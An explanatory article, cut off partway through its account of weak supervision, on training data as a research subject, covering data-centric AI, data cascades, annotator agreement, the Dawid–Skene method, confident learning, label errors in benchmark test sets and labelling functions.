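# Training Data as a Research Problem: How It Is Built, Labelled, Curated and Tested

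## Training data as an object of research

Training data is the set of examples from which a machine-learning model learns. Instead of writing out rules, as in ordinary software, a developer supplies examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until its outputs match the examples well. What the model can do afterwards, and much of how it behaves, depends on what was in the set. Yet for decades most researchers took the dataset as given and competed on model design. Researchers who study training data design, vary and measure the dataset itself.

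### Basic terms and training stages

A training example is one item the model learns from, and a label is the answer that goes with it. In a system that inspects sheet steel, an example might be a photograph of one sheet, with the label "scratch". Language models learn from text, which software first splits into units called tokens for the model to process. A token is usually a word or part of one, so "unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful". Most labels for these models come from the text itself, so nobody has to add them. After "The cat sat on the", for example, the label is whatever token the writer put next.

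The loss is a number that measures how badly the model predicts its data; lower is better. For a language model it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, averaged over all N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

If the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.25, that token adds about 1.39 to the sum, compared with about 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. Training makes small, repeated adjustments to the parameters to lower the average.

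A large language model is trained in several stages, each on different data. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, much of it from the web. Midtraining is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses more selected data, for example with a larger share of mathematics and code. Fine-tuning comes later and uses a smaller, chosen set, such as user questions, each paired with the reply a good assistant would give.

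Reinforcement learning uses tasks and a way of scoring attempts at them. The model writes its own attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from human judgement. *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (Zha, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for ChatGPT, people wrote suitable responses to prompts and ranked the model's outputs, and the rankings served as rewards. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning make up post-training.

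### Holding the model fixed

A model's score on a separate test depends on its training dataset and on its setup, which here means everything else about the model and its training, including the architecture, settings and computing budget. The usual experiment compares different setups on the same dataset and credits the difference in score to the model. The reverse experiment uses the same setup with different datasets and credits the difference to the data. Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, call the first approach model-centric and the second data-centric. The term "fixed model" is slightly loose for the second approach, since the same setup yields a different trained model from each dataset.

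The usual design, in which laboratories share a dataset, lets them compare algorithms on equal terms and reproduce one another's results, and Jakubik and colleagues credit it with much of the field's speed. But it hides many decisions made in building the dataset. People had to find the examples, people or software had to label them, and someone had to decide which to keep and in what proportion to mix, say, news, code and conversation. Stanford HAI's *Data-Centric AI* (2022), a report on a workshop held the previous month, adds earlier questions, such as whether the data measure the thing under study or only a stand-in for it. James Zou, one of the workshop's organisers, called making good datasets "an artisanal process".

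The hardest problem is telling whether one dataset is better than another. Training loss is not a reliable guide, because a developer can lower it by removing every difficult example, which may make the model worse. Jakubik and colleagues propose approximating data quality by the change in the model's performance. *The Principles of Data-Centric AI* (Jarrahi, Memariani and Guha, 2022) goes further and treats improvement in the model as the ultimate measure. *Data Excellence for AI*, an essay from Google Research, objects that such scores measure how well a model fits a dataset but not how well the dataset represents the world. This is a strong objection, because test examples often come from the same collection process as the training examples and share their gaps. Researchers can still compare datasets by holding the model fixed, but the comparison is only as good as the test they use.

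### From annotated corpora to a campaign

Careful work on data is much older than any of these terms. Between 1989 and 1996, annotators on the Penn Treebank project marked the grammar of English text. Taylor, Marcus and Santorini, who worked on the project, report that it produced about 7 million words labelled by part of speech, 3 million words labelled with basic sentence structure, and 1.6 million words of transcribed speech with hesitations and self-corrections marked. The sources ranged from IBM computer manuals to nursing notes.

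ImageNet did something similar for pictures on a far larger scale. Fei-Fei Li, then an assistant professor at Princeton, wanted a database covering thousands of kinds of object, which meant collecting and annotating millions of images over several years. Few colleagues backed the idea at first; Princeton University's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* names the computer scientist Kai Li as the senior ally who did. An annual competition used the data from 2010 to 2017, and the winning accuracy rose from 71.8% to 97.3%. Fei-Fei Li had set out to draw attention to data, but the competition compared models while keeping the data fixed.

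In about 2016, members of Hazy Research, a Stanford laboratory, began touring universities and companies to argue that models were becoming commodities and that training data would drive progress from then on. They also offered a method, "data programming", in which experts write small programs that label examples. In a later retrospective, the group estimated that after 2017, changes in how researchers fed data to models had improved accuracy on benchmarks by about ten points, while new models had improved it by a few tenths of a point. The group calls the retrospective biased and gives the figures "in round numbers", so they are better read as a statement of its thesis than as a measurement.

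Andrew Ng, who had led the Google Brain team and later founded Landing AI, a company that builds visual inspection systems, brought the idea to a wide public. *What About the Data?* (2024), a survey of data engineering, credits him with coining "data-centric AI" in 2021, and he began campaigning for the approach in March of that year. His standard example, described in *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng* (Ng, 2021), is a steel plant whose system had to recognise 39 types of defect and was right 76% of the time. Several teams spent months adjusting the model without improving its accuracy. One of Ng's engineers then worked on the data for about two weeks, and accuracy passed 90%.

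Part of the trouble was that two labellers had drawn boxes differently around specks of lubricant, which appeared in about 30 of roughly 10,000 images, and nobody had noticed. Neither labeller was wrong, but the model had no consistent rule to learn. Ng adds that, according to learning theory, error shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of examples, if the labels follow a definite rule that the model can express. Otherwise, it may shrink only in proportion to 1/√m. Cutting the error tenfold then requires ten times the data in the first case and a hundred times in the second, so consistency matters most where data are scarce.

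The steel story is weak evidence because it is a company's account of its own success with the kind of tool it sells, and because different people did the two kinds of work. The lubricant specks cannot explain much of the 14-point gain, since they concern 0.3% of the images and one of 39 defect types. Other corrections must account for most of the gain.

Ng also tested the reverse design publicly. In 2021 he announced a competition, in The Batch's *Ready, Set, Improve the Data!*, around a deliberately messy collection of handwritten Roman numerals. Entrants could fix, discard or add images, up to a cap of 10,000 according to *How We Won the First Data-Centric AI Competition*, an interview with one of the winning teams, but they could not change the model. The organisers trained the same architecture on each submitted dataset. Standing benchmarks for data work followed.

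### Was any of it new?

One objection to the campaign is that it put a new name on old work, and its supporters concede most of the facts. Hazy Research's *What Data‑Centric AI is Not* dates training on cheap, imperfect labels to at least the 1990s, along with active learning, in which the system picks the examples most worth labelling. It traces data augmentation, or making altered copies of examples, arguably back to Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks. Engineers outside research could also claim to have done such work before the campaign. *What can Data-Centric AI Learn from Data and ML Engineering?* (Polyzotis and Zaharia, 2021) points out that many organisations already build and maintain applications solely to produce high-quality data.

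The surveys' answer is that earlier work was scattered. Jarrahi and colleagues describe it as piecemeal and ad hoc, mostly the initiative of individuals, with data preparation treated as a step to get through once before the real work began. Zha, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric AI*, also describe isolated initiatives on specific tasks, and add that research had gone more into processing existing data than into collecting and labelling it. This reply is fair, but it shows only that there was room for a field, not that the field had new methods.

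Hazy Research argues more convincingly that circumstances had changed. Deep learning was not a new idea in 2014 either, but by then there was enough hardware and data to make it practical. By 2021, teams could download a good model for free for many applications, so the data were the part they could still improve. A doctor or a factory inspector can also correct data far more easily than network code. Zha and colleagues cite the GPT language models as a further sign, since GPT-3 changed little in GPT-2's architecture but was trained on a much larger and better dataset. But GPT-3 was also a far larger model, so the comparison does not show how much the data contributed, a problem the model-fixed design is meant to remove.

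### Data cascades

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) provides the best-known evidence on why so few people wanted to work on data despite its importance. Between May and July 2020, the Google team interviewed 53 people who were applying AI in areas where mistakes can hurt someone, such as cancer diagnosis, crop disease, lending, road safety and the prevention of poaching. Twenty-three worked in or on India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. More than half were at startups, and the rest were at large companies or universities.

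The study's central term is the data cascade, which the researchers define as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues", with costs that build up over time. A small fault enters early, usually while someone is defining or collecting the data, and nothing flags it. It surfaces much later as a failure of the model. Ninety-two per cent of the interviewees had met at least one cascade, and 45.3% had met two or more in a given project. The researchers sorted them by origin:

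| Origin of the cascade | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | United States (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a messy physical world | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Too little knowledge of the application domain | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25% |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

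Cascades caused by physical conditions took the longest to appear, sometimes two to three years. Teams had trained models on clean images, but then rain shifted a traffic camera or dust settled on the lens of an eye scanner. In a case of poor documentation, collaborators changed the format of a medical robotics dataset without understanding its context, and the project lost four months of data.

A wildlife project in India shows how missing domain knowledge can undermine a model. The model predicted where poachers would strike, but the rangers who received the predictions disputed them. Most of the poaching attacks were missing from the data. A test set drawn from the same records would have omitted the same attacks, so the model could still have scored well. Sambasivan and colleagues reach the same conclusion as *Data Excellence for AI*, and want measures of the data itself that teams can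 apply before they have a model to evaluate.

The interviewees said bluntly that new models bring publications, citations and jobs, whereas improvements to data are hard to track and seldom rewarded. The paper's title quotes one of them, who worked on healthcare in India. Clients expected "magic" and resisted paying for careful collection. University courses used small, clean datasets, so graduates had never built a dataset themselves, yet 74% of the interviewees had to collect data from scratch. The people who collected the data also had little incentive to do it well. One community health worker in India had stopped taking care over the records because the salary was 3,000 rupees a month either way.

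The percentages come from interviews that asked directly where data problems enter, and the researchers recruited participants through professional networks and personal contacts. The 92% figure therefore describes these 53 people and is not a failure rate for AI projects. The regional columns are based on very small groups (12.5% of the Americans is two people). The researchers also call cascades largely avoidable. This is plausible because a few teams did avoid them, but the researchers had no matched projects to compare. The account of incentives is more reliable because it depends less on counting.

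A more recent study suggests that better incentives would probably not be enough. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners in nine organisations between April and June 2026. Many worked in the car industry, where data work is mature and safety depends on it. Faults in the data still passed from one stage to the next. Each team could vouch for its own source, model or check, but nobody was responsible for how these fitted together. Once a model had learned from faulty data, it was hard to tell which data had caused its behaviour. Some teams now use models to look for bad labels because people cannot inspect everything, but those models can inherit blind spots from the labels they learned from.

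Inspection cannot reveal every gap in a dataset. One product owner in that study analyses vehicle crash data. The worst collisions destroy the recording hardware, so a team can study 10,000 crashes and still lack the 10% that, by the product owner's figures, account for 95% of fatal accidents.

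## Labels from people and how their errors are found

A complete dataset can still contain wrong labels. People produce many labels by hand, often for a small payment per item. They misread instructions, lose concentration, lack the necessary knowledge or meet items that have no single right answer. Researchers find such errors mostly by comparing the labels that several people gave the same item or, if only one person labelled it, by comparing that label with a model's prediction.

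### From guidelines to one recorded answer

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, describe the conventional procedure. The organisers design the task and write guidelines, two or more annotators label a sample independently, and the organisers measure how often the annotators agree. If agreement is too low, the organisers revise the task or the guidelines and try again. Once it is high enough, the annotators divide up the data and one person labels each item. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, report that often more than 90% of the items are seen by only one annotator, because using more annotators would cost too much. The agreement figure published with a dataset therefore describes only the small shared sample, and Passonneau and Carpenter were surprised how rarely anyone asked whether that sample resembled the rest of the data.

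Crowdsourcing, in which many online workers each do small tasks, made it cheaper to collect several answers per item. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports that ImageNet used about 25,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such tasks. The simplest way to combine their answers into one label is a majority vote. Combining answers helps. In CIFAR-10N, a set of human labels for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, single-annotator labels are wrong for 17.2% of the images and combined labels for 9.0% (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026, *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*). But a majority vote gives careless and careful annotators the same weight, and it works poorly when annotators tend to make the same mistakes.

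### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can look high for no good reason. If two inspectors each call 95% of steel sheets sound, they will agree on about 90% of sheets even if they never look at them. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected if each annotator kept the same overall proportions of answers but assigned them at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

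Suppose two inspectors look at 100 photographs. Both say "scratch" for 30 and both say "no scratch" for 45. The first inspector alone sees a scratch in 10, and the second alone in 15. They agree on 75 photographs, so p_o = 0.75. The first says "scratch" 40% of the time and the second 45%, so p_e = 0.40 × 0.45 + 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.51. Kappa is then 0.24 / 0.49, or about 0.49.

Whether 0.49 is good enough is partly a matter of custom. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026), a paper on educational data, reports recommended minimums from 0.4 to 0.8. It argues for using kappa to locate disagreements and sharpen definitions instead of as a pass mark. One reason to avoid a pass mark is that kappa depends heavily on how common each category is. With two categories, two annotators who are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes agree on 82% of items. If the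 categories are equally common, kappa is 0.64, but if one covers 95% of the items, kappa falls to about 0.25, even though the annotators' accuracy is unchanged.

High agreement can also mislead, because annotators who make the same mistake agree. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that two annotators who always gave the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question would agree perfectly. Thomas and colleagues give a more realistic case, in which annotators define a pupil's engagement as raising a hand. They could label this very consistently and still miss every pupil who was engaged but quiet. Kappa measures how consistent a group of annotators is, but not which annotator is better or how likely a particular label is to be right.

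### The Dawid–Skene method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, described a method for estimating both the true labels and each annotator's error rates. They applied it to patient records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and record different answers, and the true answer is unknown. They gave each doctor a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true category and a column for each possible answer. Each entry is the probability that the doctor gives the column's answer when the row's category is the true one. A perfect annotator's matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

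With the true answers, anyone could fill in the matrices by counting. With the matrices, anyone could work out the likely true answers. The method has neither, so it alternates between them. Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018), in *Fast Dawid-Skene*, set out the formulas, which amount to the following steps:

1. Give every item a provisional answer, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each annotator's confusion matrix by counting answers against the provisional truth. After the first round the provisional truth is a set of probabilities, so items count as fractions. If an annotator answered "dent" for three photographs whose current probabilities of showing a scratch are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, that adds up to 2.0 scratches called dents. Dividing by the total number of scratches the annotator saw, counted in the same way, gives the error rate.
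3. Estimate how common each category is by averaging the probabilities over all items.
4. Recompute the probabilities for each item with Bayes' rule: P(true category is c) is proportional to (how common c is) × (the product, over annotators, of the probability that each would give the answer they gave if c were true).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter work through step 4 for one item. Category 1 makes up 20% of the data and category 2 the other 80%. Two annotators answer 1 and a third answers 2. If the truth is 1, they give those answers with probabilities 0.75, 0.65 and 0.10. If it is 2, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.80. The products are

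category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

so category 2 has a probability of 0.89, against the majority. The base rate is only part of the reason. With the categories equally common, category 2 would still win with about 66%, because the third annotator is much more reliable than the other two. The same calculation gives no weight to a worker who clicks at random, since that worker's answers are equally likely whatever the truth. It even extracts information from someone who is consistently biased.

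Passonneau and Carpenter tried Dawid and Skene's method on the meanings of words in context, a task on which trained annotators had agreed poorly for many words. They collected up to 25 crowdsourced labels per sentence for 45 words, at less than half the cost of the conventional approach, and the method gave most sentences a highly certain label. However, that certainty depends on the method's assumption that annotators err independently once the true category is fixed. Hard items break this assumption, as one of the two researchers had seen in an earlier project to mark names in text, where annotators missed the same difficult names. The method would count such a shared miss as several independent confirmations and become more confident in the wrong answer.

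It also needs a lot of data, because the number of probabilities to estimate grows with the number of annotators times the square of the number of categories. With 100 annotators and 10 categories, there are 9,000 to estimate. Speed is less of a problem, since Sinha and colleagues reach similar accuracy up to about eight times faster by choosing a single best answer for each item after every round instead of carrying probabilities forward.

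### Error or disagreement

All of this assumes that each item has one true category. Aroyo and Welty reject that assumption for any task that involves interpretation. In their experiments, crowd workers read medical sentences and marked the relation between two highlighted terms. One sentence described the use of DDT in the Second World War, when antibiotics were in short supply, to control the insects that carry typhus. Workers disagreed about whether it meant that antibiotics treat typhus, prevent it or neither. They all agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. The disagreement reflects real vagueness in the first sentence, and a majority vote would hide it.

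Their alternative is to keep the whole distribution of answers by recording how many workers chose each relation for each sentence. The distribution stabilized at about 15 workers per sentence. These counts also help distinguish careless work from ambiguous sentences, because a careless worker disagrees with the others on many sentences, while an ambiguous sentence divides workers who usually agree. Aroyo and Welty remove the least clear sentences before scoring the workers, so that workers aren't penalized for being given difficult ones, and report that their scores are more than 90% effective at identifying poor work.

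They also doubt two common remedies, more detailed guidelines and expert annotators. Such guidelines raise agreement, but sometimes by making annotators record what they do not believe. One set of rules, which took over a year to write, required annotators to treat geographic relations as fixed, so a sentence about a woman who had come "here" to get away from the capital counted as placing her in the capital. Experts were no more accurate than the crowd overall (79% against 81%), and they tended to mark relations they knew to be true even where the sentence did not express them.

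The experiments show that some items have more than one defensible answer, and that a single label cannot distinguish these items from the others. Aroyo and Welty's general claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative goes well beyond this evidence. Some labels are wrong, such as "dog" for a photograph of a cat.

The issue matters more when labels depend on values. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Most annotation tasks use three to five raters per item, but here 123 people in the United States, recruited to balance age and ethnic groups, each rated all 350 conversations on 16 safety criteria. The groups differed in how much their members agreed with one another, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed most by a chance-corrected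 score, while white raters agreed most by the share of raters choosing the most popular answer. Although the project was designed to preserve disagreement, the team removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers in the wider field have hardly taken this point into account. Their review of annotation research published at seven leading conferences between 2020 and 2025 describes a "consensus trap", in which standard practice treats human disagreement as technical noise.

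Even when annotators make no mistakes, the same label can mean different things in different datasets. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, trained one language model with a separate output for each of three emotion datasets and ran all the outputs on the same texts. On 2,765 social media texts, the "fear" output trained on one dataset marked 71% as fearful, while the output trained on another marked 8%. The two ranked the texts in nearly the same order, so most of the gap came from how readily each applied the label, and much of that came from how common the label was in its training data. The problem was worse for "surprise", because the outputs disagreed about which texts expressed it. Researchers comparing two collections of tweets would have reached opposite conclusions about which contained more surprise, depending on the dataset they had trained on.

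There are still good practical reasons to collect only one label per item. With 150,000 judgements, a developer can label 150,000 items once or 10,000 items 15 times, and for a task like recognising handwritten digits the extra opinions are mostly wasted. Some tasks also need a rule more than a range of opinions, as with the boxes around lubricant specks in Andrew Ng's steel plant. A deployed system must eventually act, for example by blocking a reply or letting it through, but this is a weaker reason to collect one label. A developer who has the distribution of answers can choose a cut-off later, and the distribution cannot be recovered from a single verdict. A sensible compromise is to collect several answers for a sample of items, find out which kinds divide people, and collect extra judgements for those.

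### Comparisons for chat models

Many of the labels used to train chat models are comparisons. A rater reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Besides ChatGPT, Ibrahim and colleagues name Gemini and Llama among the systems whose developers relied on large amounts of crowdsourced labels, including preferences. The comparisons may train a separate model, whose scores then serve as the rewards in reinforcement learning. Alternatively, direct preference optimisation trains the chat model on the comparisons themselves. Both usually start from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choice from the 1950s, which gives each reply a score s and assumes that

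P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The gap between the scores is about 0.4 if 60% of raters prefer A and about 2.2 if 90% do. This model represents disagreement as a small gap, so disagreement is not necessarily a fault in the data.

The same rate of agreement can result from raters' mistakes or from real differences in taste. Suppose two raters agree on 70% of pairs. Every pair might have a better reply that each rater picks 82% of the time, or the raters might make no mistakes and the population might be split 82 to 18 on every pair. Developers would want to correct the raters in the first case and keep the split in the second, but they can't tell the two apart from a single vote per pair. They can when many people rate the same set of pairs, as in the DICES ratings, because careless raters disagree with the others even on easy pairs, while people with different tastes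 disagree in a consistent direction.

Random and shared errors also have different effects. If a fifth of the votes are random clicks, a pair that careful raters would split 90 to 10 comes out at 82 to 18, and the score gap shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5. The replies stay in the same order, and more votes will measure the gap more precisely. But if the raters share a habit, such as preferring longer replies whatever their content, the scores shift in one direction and training rewards length. More votes from the same raters only make the wrong scores more certain.

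### Finding errors when each item has one label

Most datasets keep one label per item and no record of who gave it, which rules out Dawid and Skene's method. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) instead check the recorded labels using only a model's predicted probability of every class for each item. A model may reproduce the label of an item it was trained on, so they split the data into parts, train on all but one, predict the part left out, and repeat until every item has a prediction.

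Models give systematically higher probabilities to some classes than to others, so confident learning sets a separate threshold for each class rather than flagging every item whose most probable class differs from its label. The threshold for "dent" is the average probability of "dent" among items labelled "dent". An item counts as a likely dent if its probability of "dent" reaches that threshold. If it reaches the thresholds of several classes, it goes to the most probable of them.

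Take eight invented photographs of steel sheets:

| Photo | Recorded label | Probability of scratch | Probability of dent | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | scratch | 0.90 | 0.10 | scratch |
| 2 | scratch | 0.80 | 0.20 | scratch |
| 3 | scratch | 0.70 | 0.30 | scratch |
| 4 | scratch | 0.20 | 0.80 | dent |
| 5 | dent | 0.40 | 0.60 | dent |
| 6 | dent | 0.55 | 0.45 | dent |
| 7 | dent | 0.58 | 0.42 | dent |
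| 8 | dent | 0.95 | 0.05 | scratch |

The threshold for "scratch" is the average of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.20, which is 0.65. For "dent" it is the average of 0.60, 0.45, 0.42 and 0.05, which is 0.38. The simple rule would have flagged photos 4, 6, 7 and 8. With the thresholds, photos 6 and 7 stay dents, because 0.45 and 0.42 are fairly high for a model that rarely gives dents much probability. The count table is:

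| | Counted as scratch | Counted as dent |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled scratch | 3 | 1 |
| Labelled dent | 1 | 3 |

The entries off the diagonal, photos 4 and 8, are the suspected errors, so the estimated error rate is 2 in 8. In a larger dataset, some items reach no threshold and are not counted, so the method scales up each row to sum to the number of items with that label. Dividing each entry by the size of the dataset then gives an estimate of how often each class receives each wrong label.

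The calculation assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. This is partly reasonable, since people mislabel leopards as jaguars more often than as bathtubs, but they are also more likely to mislabel a blurred photo of a leopard than a sharp one. The method misses errors so regular that the model has learned them as a rule. It also flags unusual but correct items, so a person needs to check what it flags.

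### Errors in ten famous test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied confident learning to ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound, concentrating on the test sets. Five Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each flagged item, or a random sample of the flagged items in the two largest datasets. For each item, they chose the recorded label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. A recorded label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers supported it.

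| Dataset | Content | Items | Flagged items checked | Confirmed errors | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs | 29,780 | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | photographs | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
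| QuickDraw | sketches | 50.4 million | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 7,532 | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 10.0 million | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 20,371 | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

The average error rate is 3.3%, which is a lower bound because people checked only flagged items. When experts examined 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the method had not flagged, they found fault with 16% of the labels, which would put the total for ImageNet near 20%. These errors include incomplete labels. More than half of the 16% were pictures that contained two of the listed objects, so the recorded label was incomplete but not false. Of the 2,916 confirmed ImageNet errors, 1,428 had a clearly better label that a majority of workers agreed on.

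The audit's best-known result is that correcting the labels nearly reversed the ranking of 34 published models on the mislabelled ImageNet pictures, though it left their order largely unchanged over the whole test set. On the mislabelled pictures, NASNet-large, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while ResNet-18, a much smaller one, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models have learned the annotators' habitual mistakes and so score higher on the original labels by repeating them.

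Some reversal on that subset is inevitable, since a model that matches the wrong label cannot also match the right one. The way the pictures were selected may add to it. The team used ResNet-50 to flag them, so the subset consists of cases where that model disagreed with the original label, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second. Even so, label errors can make a test favour the worse model. If 10% of a test's labels are wrong, a model that is right on 95% of the correctly labelled items and never repeats an annotator's mistake scores 85.5%. A model that is right on only 90% of those items but repeats 60% of the mistakes scores 87%. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on corrected ImageNet labels if the share of mislabelled pictures rose from about 3% to 9%.

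*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) found far higher error rates in a more demanding task. It audited two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into first-order logic, a formal language in which a computer can check whether a conclusion follows. Two reviewers trained in logic split 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS between them, then checked each other's half. The formula was wrong in 42.5% of the FOLIO items and 42% of the MALLS items. Most of the incorrect formulas were grammatical but had the wrong meaning, which software cannot easily detect. GPT-4 had written the MALLS pairs, but the dataset's creators had said that people checked these test items.

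The reviewers counted ambiguity separately from error, in line with Aroyo and Welty's view. They judged that 17.8% of the FOLIO sentences and 51% of the MALLS sentences had more than one defensible translation. For example, "Every student read a book" may mean that all the students read the same book or that each read some book, not necessarily the same one. A test with a single reference formula counts translations of the other readings as wrong.

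Brunello and colleagues then retested three language models on the corrected data. Measured accuracy rose by 11 to 23 points on FOLIO and by 16 to 20 on MALLS. Not all of the gain comes from better labels, because the models also received corrected lists of the symbols they were to use. The corrections also widened the gap between models. On the original FOLIO labels, Gemma 4 scored 50.9% and Qwen3 47.5%, a difference of 3.4 points. On the corrected labels they scored 74.2% and 58.5%, a difference of 15.7 points.

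### Wrong labels in training

Wrong training labels change the model, whereas wrong test labels only distort the measurement of it. The change is often smaller than one would expect, because the correct label can still be the most common one for each kind of object. If 60% of the labels in a ten-class dataset were moved at random to other classes, each kind of object would still have the correct label 40% of the time and any particular wrong label less than 7% of the time. Northcutt and colleagues cite several earlier studies that consider deep networks naturally robust to label noise for similar reasons. This robustness fails when annotators consistently make the same mistake, and it weakens when training continues long enough for the network to fit individual wrong labels.

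Li and colleagues studied networks in that last condition. They fine-tuned image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, using data with known errors from human annotators, web searches and random changes that the researchers made. Training continued well past peak test accuracy, until the networks reproduced nearly all of the wrong labels. Comparing a network's predictions with its training labels was then almost useless for finding errors. For one network, it caught 1% of the errors in the worst CIFAR-10N labels, of which 40.2% are wrong.

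Their own test compares the patterns of parameter changes that each example would cause if training continued. The pattern for a cat labelled "dog" differs from the pattern for ordinary dogs, and changing its label to "cat" makes it fit the other cats. The test flags an example when changing its label improves the fit. In the same network, it caught 72% of the errors, and 97% of its flags were correct.

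Retraining without the flagged examples raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy image settings, by 11.6 points on average and by up to 47. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by no more than two points, so the gain came from removing wrong labels. Confident learning did about as well but needed four extra training runs. The average doesn't show how much cleaning would help an ordinary dataset, because some settings had 60% artificial noise and all the models were trained long enough to fit the errors. On ImageNet, where errors are rarer, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang had found only a moderate improvement from cleaning the training data.

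Northcutt and colleagues recommend that teams with a limited budget put high-quality labels in the test set first, even if the training labels have to be worse. That order makes sense, because a team without a reliable test set cannot tell whether cleaning the training data helped. The researchers wrote that how best to divide the remaining money was an open question.

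## Labels from programs: weak supervision

The ten-thousandth item costs about as much to label by hand as the first, and if a project redefines its categories, the annotators may have to start again. In weak supervision, researchers collect labels from cheap, imperfect sources, such as databases, keyword rules and older models, combine the labels statistically, and train a model on the result. People still supply the knowledge, but they write it down once as a program, which a computer can apply to any number of items.

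### From databases to labelling functions

One of the most popular forms of weak supervision is distant supervision, which matches a database of known facts against a collection of text. Suppose a developer wants a model that finds statements in the news that two people are married. A program can take a database of married couples, search the articles for sentences that name both members of a couple, and label those sentences as positive examples without anyone reading them. Many of the labels will be wrong, because a sentence can name two spouses without saying that they are married. The program will also miss couples who are not in the database. In *Snorkel*, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) tested a model trained this way with DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. Only 9.9% of the pairs the model marked as married were correct, and it found 34.8% of the correct pairs.

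Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, turned this one trick into a general method. Their basic unit is the labelling function, a small program that looks at an example and either returns a label or abstains. In their main illustration, each example is a gene and a disease that appear together in a scientific text, and the label records whether the text says that the gene causes the disease. They describe three functions for the task:

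- One looks the pair up in a database of known relations. It labels few examples, but fairly accurately. This is ordinary distant supervision.
- Another applies a rule of thumb to the text. It labels many more examples, less accurately.
- The last combines a database with a rule of thumb.

Labelling functions can be simple. One in the 2017 paper checks whether the word "causes" appears between the names of a chemical and a disease. If it does, the function returns yes when the chemical comes first and no when the disease comes first. Otherwise it abstains. It would wrongly return yes for "there is no evidence that magnesium causes weakness", but a function only has to be right more often than not. Older classifiers and individual crowd workers can also serve as labelling functions.

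### A model of the votes

Thirty labelling functions can give up to thirty labels for each example, some of them contradictory, with no correct labels to check them against. In earlier projects, the researchers and their collaborators had written scripts that tried such rules in a fixed order and used the label from the first rule that applied. Experts often needed weeks to tune these scripts. Data programming replaces the fixed order with a label model, a statistical model that estimates how accurate each function is and combines the functions' labels into one probabilistic label for each example.

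The simplest version assumes that yes and no are equally common. Function i votes on an example with probability β_i, its coverage, and when it votes it is right with probability α_i, its accuracy. Once the true label is fixed, the functions vote independently. To get the probability of a particular set of votes together with a particular true label, start with ½ and multiply by one factor for each function:

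- β_i α_i if its vote matches the true label
- β_i (1 − α_i) if its vote is the opposite
- 1 − β_i if it abstains

For a function with a coverage of 0.4 and an accuracy of 0.9, the factors are 0.36, 0.04 and 0.60.

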